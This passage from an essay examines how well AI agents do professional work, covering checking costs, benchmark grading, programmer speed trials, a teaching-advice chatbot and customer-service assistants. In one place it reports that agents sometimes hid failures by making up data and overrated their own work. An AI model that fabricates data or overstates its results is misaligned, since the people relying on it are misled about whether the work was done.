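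The score a tool needs also depends on the job. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) points out that a voicemail transcript with some errors is still useful, while a court transcript with the same errors is not. A single success rate can hide how much the errors matter. GDPval, for example, counts a clumsy slide and a dangerous diagnosis as one loss each. When other experts examined the cases in which GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they often thought its work was usable but weaker. They rated about 3 per cent as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

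### The work of checking

A professional who uses an agent has to find out whether its work is any good. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what this does to the time saved. A GDPval task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and checking a model's attempt took 109. Suppose she checks GPT-5's work, uses it if it is good enough and otherwise does the task herself. With a success rate of 39 per cent, the expected time is:

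109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 355 minutes

The model itself needs about five minutes more, so she saves about 11 per cent of her time, even though the model is 90 times faster than she is. With GPT-4o, which succeeded only 12.5 per cent of the time, she would take 15 per cent longer than working alone. A model must succeed on more than about 27 per cent of tasks (109 ÷ 404) to save her time. At 83 per cent, by the same calculation, she would need about three hours instead of nearly seven.

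Checking an agent's work takes know-how. In one Remote Labor Index project, a client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The Center for AI Safety explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen. To notice this, a client has to open the model in the right software and know what to look for.

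An AI judge often missed problems of this sort. The researchers had adjusted it to match human judges' verdicts on earlier models, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 per cent. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. A company that tracked its progress with such a judge could therefore tell that a new model was better but wrongly believe it was ready for clients.

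Human judges also make mistakes. The professionals who graded GDPval agreed 71 per cent of the time. Scale Labs reports 94.4 per cent agreement for the Remote Labor Index, but this is weak evidence that the judges are reliable, because almost every project fails. Two judges who each rejected 97.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. Agreement between judges will become a more useful check as agents succeed more often.

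### Watching agents and people at work

Most of these tests compare finished work, but *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares the steps that people and agents took in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents tried to do nearly everything by writing code, even design, which people did by eye. They were 88 per cent faster and cost at least 90 per cent less, but their work was worse, and they sometimes hid failures by making up data.

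An agent can work differently from an expert and still do the job well. If a program can lay out a page correctly, nobody needs to drag the pictures into place. But a designer who looks at the page as she works sees a mistake as soon as she makes it, so she does part of the checking along the way. An agent that doesn't look at the page has to check it separately. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work, and that adding a second agent to criticise it improved the results.

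In early 2025 METR, another research group that evaluates AI, tested how AI affects experts' speed on work they know well. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had contributed to for years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20 per cent.

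One possible reason is that these projects had many unwritten standards, such as which old code to leave alone. The AI's suggestions did not account for these standards, so the programmers, who knew them, spent time checking and correcting the suggestions. METR could not establish how much this mattered compared with other causes, such as the size of the projects.

In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, by contrast, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, though either result could have been due to chance. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks that they did not want to risk doing by hand. The trial therefore lost some of the tasks on which AI helped most. The slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to how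 AI affects programmers' speed now, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason not to rely on users' impressions.

Research is harder than a programming task because someone has to decide what would count as a convincing answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often this happens, and researchers may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. Still, scoring only the engineering would have given the agents high marks for work that the researchers rejected.

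### Consultations that nobody could record

GDPval's experts could turn their work into tasks because it had produced documents. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* reports an ethnography of a team whose experts worked mostly through conversation. In the summer of 2025, three developers at an American university were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. Consultants at the university's teaching centre gave such advice every day, and the team wanted to train and test the model on recordings of these conversations.

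The team gave up this plan because recording might have changed what lecturers were willing to say, or kept them away altogether. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* follows what the developers did instead:

1. They staged consultations with four participants. This gave them too little material, and the transcripts needed a lot of editing to remove fillers and short answers.
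2. They built a program that played the part of a lecturer, and 18 consultants typed replies to it. This produced more than 130 conversations, which were useful for testing but too few for training.
3. They used a language model to generate 1,000 synthetic conversations that imitated the typed ones, and trained the chatbot on those. They had no time to check the synthetic conversations first.

Each decision was sensible given the team's deadlines, but each made the data less like a real consultation. A lecturer whose class is going badly may arrive upset and worried about losing her job. The consultant's short answers, which the team regarded as clutter in a transcript, may get her to explain the real problem. A simulated lecturer who opens with a clear question doesn't need to be drawn out, so the consultants had no chance to show this skill.

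The consultants also had mixed feelings about handing over their methods. One described giving the program "all my tips and tricks" even though it might take the job. They received hourly pay but had little control over what happened to their contributions later. They were willing to help largely because they trusted the university and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company.

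The study shows how a team that respected its experts ended up training a model on synthetic conversations in which no expert had taken part. It followed one team for 12 weeks and ended before lecturers used the chatbot in earnest, so it can't establish that this training made the advice worse.

### Customer service, replaced and assisted

Customer-service departments have far more recorded conversations than a university teaching centre, and companies have been quick to automate customer service. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, reversed the cuts and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant.

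This case is limited evidence about AI. The bank misjudged how much work remained, which could have happened even if the bot handled its own calls perfectly. Customers whose problems the bot had not solved may also have called again, but the public dispute did not settle this. The reversal shows that the number of calls a bot takes is a poor guide to how many people a company can do without.

Customer-facing staff may also have work to do after software makes a decision. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers who used AI systems, five of them in banking. Software approved or refused loans, and the bankers had to explain its decisions to customers. If a banker doesn't know why the software refused a loan, she can't tell the customer what to change before applying again. A task list would probably describe this work as passing on a decision, which sounds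 easy to automate.

The best study of AI in customer service, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), supports a much more favourable view of what a model can learn from experts. It followed about 5,000 people who gave technical support by text chat for a business-software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant read the conversation and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

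The model's developers had trained it on the company's past conversations, along with data on their outcomes and on which workers were the top performers. The model could learn what the best workers did differently without anyone having to interview them. For example, a skilled worker might ask about the customer's software version before suggesting anything, or calm an angry customer before starting on the problem.

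Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. The gain was about 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced workers. The best workers became only slightly faster, and their quality fell slightly. The novices' messages also became more like those of the best workers. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, workers who had used it for some time did better than they had before they started using it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions.

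The assistant was mostly not introduced at random, and all the workers served one company. But the pattern is what one would expect if the model had learned the best workers' methods, since advice based on those methods would help the best workers little. Builders of expert systems spent years trying to learn such methods by interviewing specialists. This model learned enough of them from records to help thousands of people, although the best workers may never have been able to explain them.

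### Know-how that leaves traces

Text chat is unusually well suited to learning expertise from records. The support worker sees little of the customer except the words on the screen, and the record preserves those words, her replies and, at least roughly, the outcome. A model trained on these records has nearly the same information as the expert and can learn which of her habits worked. The sepsis records, by contrast, included a doctor's order but not whatever had made the doctor uneasy.

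The same distinction matters more than whether an expert can explain what she knows. Yuan (2026) argues in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* that experts often rely on faint signs of trouble that documents and activity logs do not capture. This is plausible, but the paper sets out a vision and has no data on how often it happens. The CONCERN system is a partial counterexample because the times of nurses' extra checks reveal their worry, which shows that tacit knowledge can leave a trace in what people do.

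A model can sometimes acquire a skill even when the experts' records leave out most of it. A published mathematical proof usually omits the failed attempts and hunches that led to it, yet models have become very good at research-level mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. According to Hinchcliffe, about 1,000 Anthropic agents took 30 hours in November 2026 to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

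Many experts had expected such problems to stay out of reach for much longer. They didn't, partly because a computer can check many mathematical answers, and every step of a proof written in a suitable language. A model can therefore make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, without anyone telling it how experts think. It can learn to write computer programs in the same way when they come with good tests. So expertise that nobody has written down is beyond AI only if it is also hard for the AI to practise and find out whether it was right.

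How difficult a task is for people is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken freelancers longer. The Center for AI Safety reports that the models of July 2026 could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but finished some programming projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

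The know-how that is hardest to learn leaves few traces and gets little feedback. The teaching consultant's conversations, for example, are confidential, and recording them might change them. If a lecturer's course goes better next year, it is hard to tell whether her advice was the reason. An experienced home care aide who decides that a client's silence is nothing to worry about may leave no record, because she takes no action. Even where records exist, people may have falsified them, as the account managers did with their sales leads.

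Some of these gaps are temporary. The engineer finding out why trucks leave the factory late will look at production logs, old emails and complaints from the night shift, and an employer could give an agent access to all of these. A camera could record the two workers winding the cable, if they agreed to it. An agent that can ask questions could find out why the second worker watches the cable by asking, as the engineer would. If developers leave such context out of a test, the scores don't show whether agents can find it.

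Using a model can also change the records that the next model learns from. Before the support company introduced its assistant, people wrote every good reply in its files. If most workers now send what the assistant suggests, new conversations will increasingly consist of the assistant's own advice. This does little harm while customers' problems stay the same. But when the company releases new software with new faults, somebody has to work out the first good answers, and the workers best able to do that are the ones who gained least from the assistant. If the company pays everyone alike because the assistant has made novices nearly as fast, it may lose the people whose conversations it needs for training.
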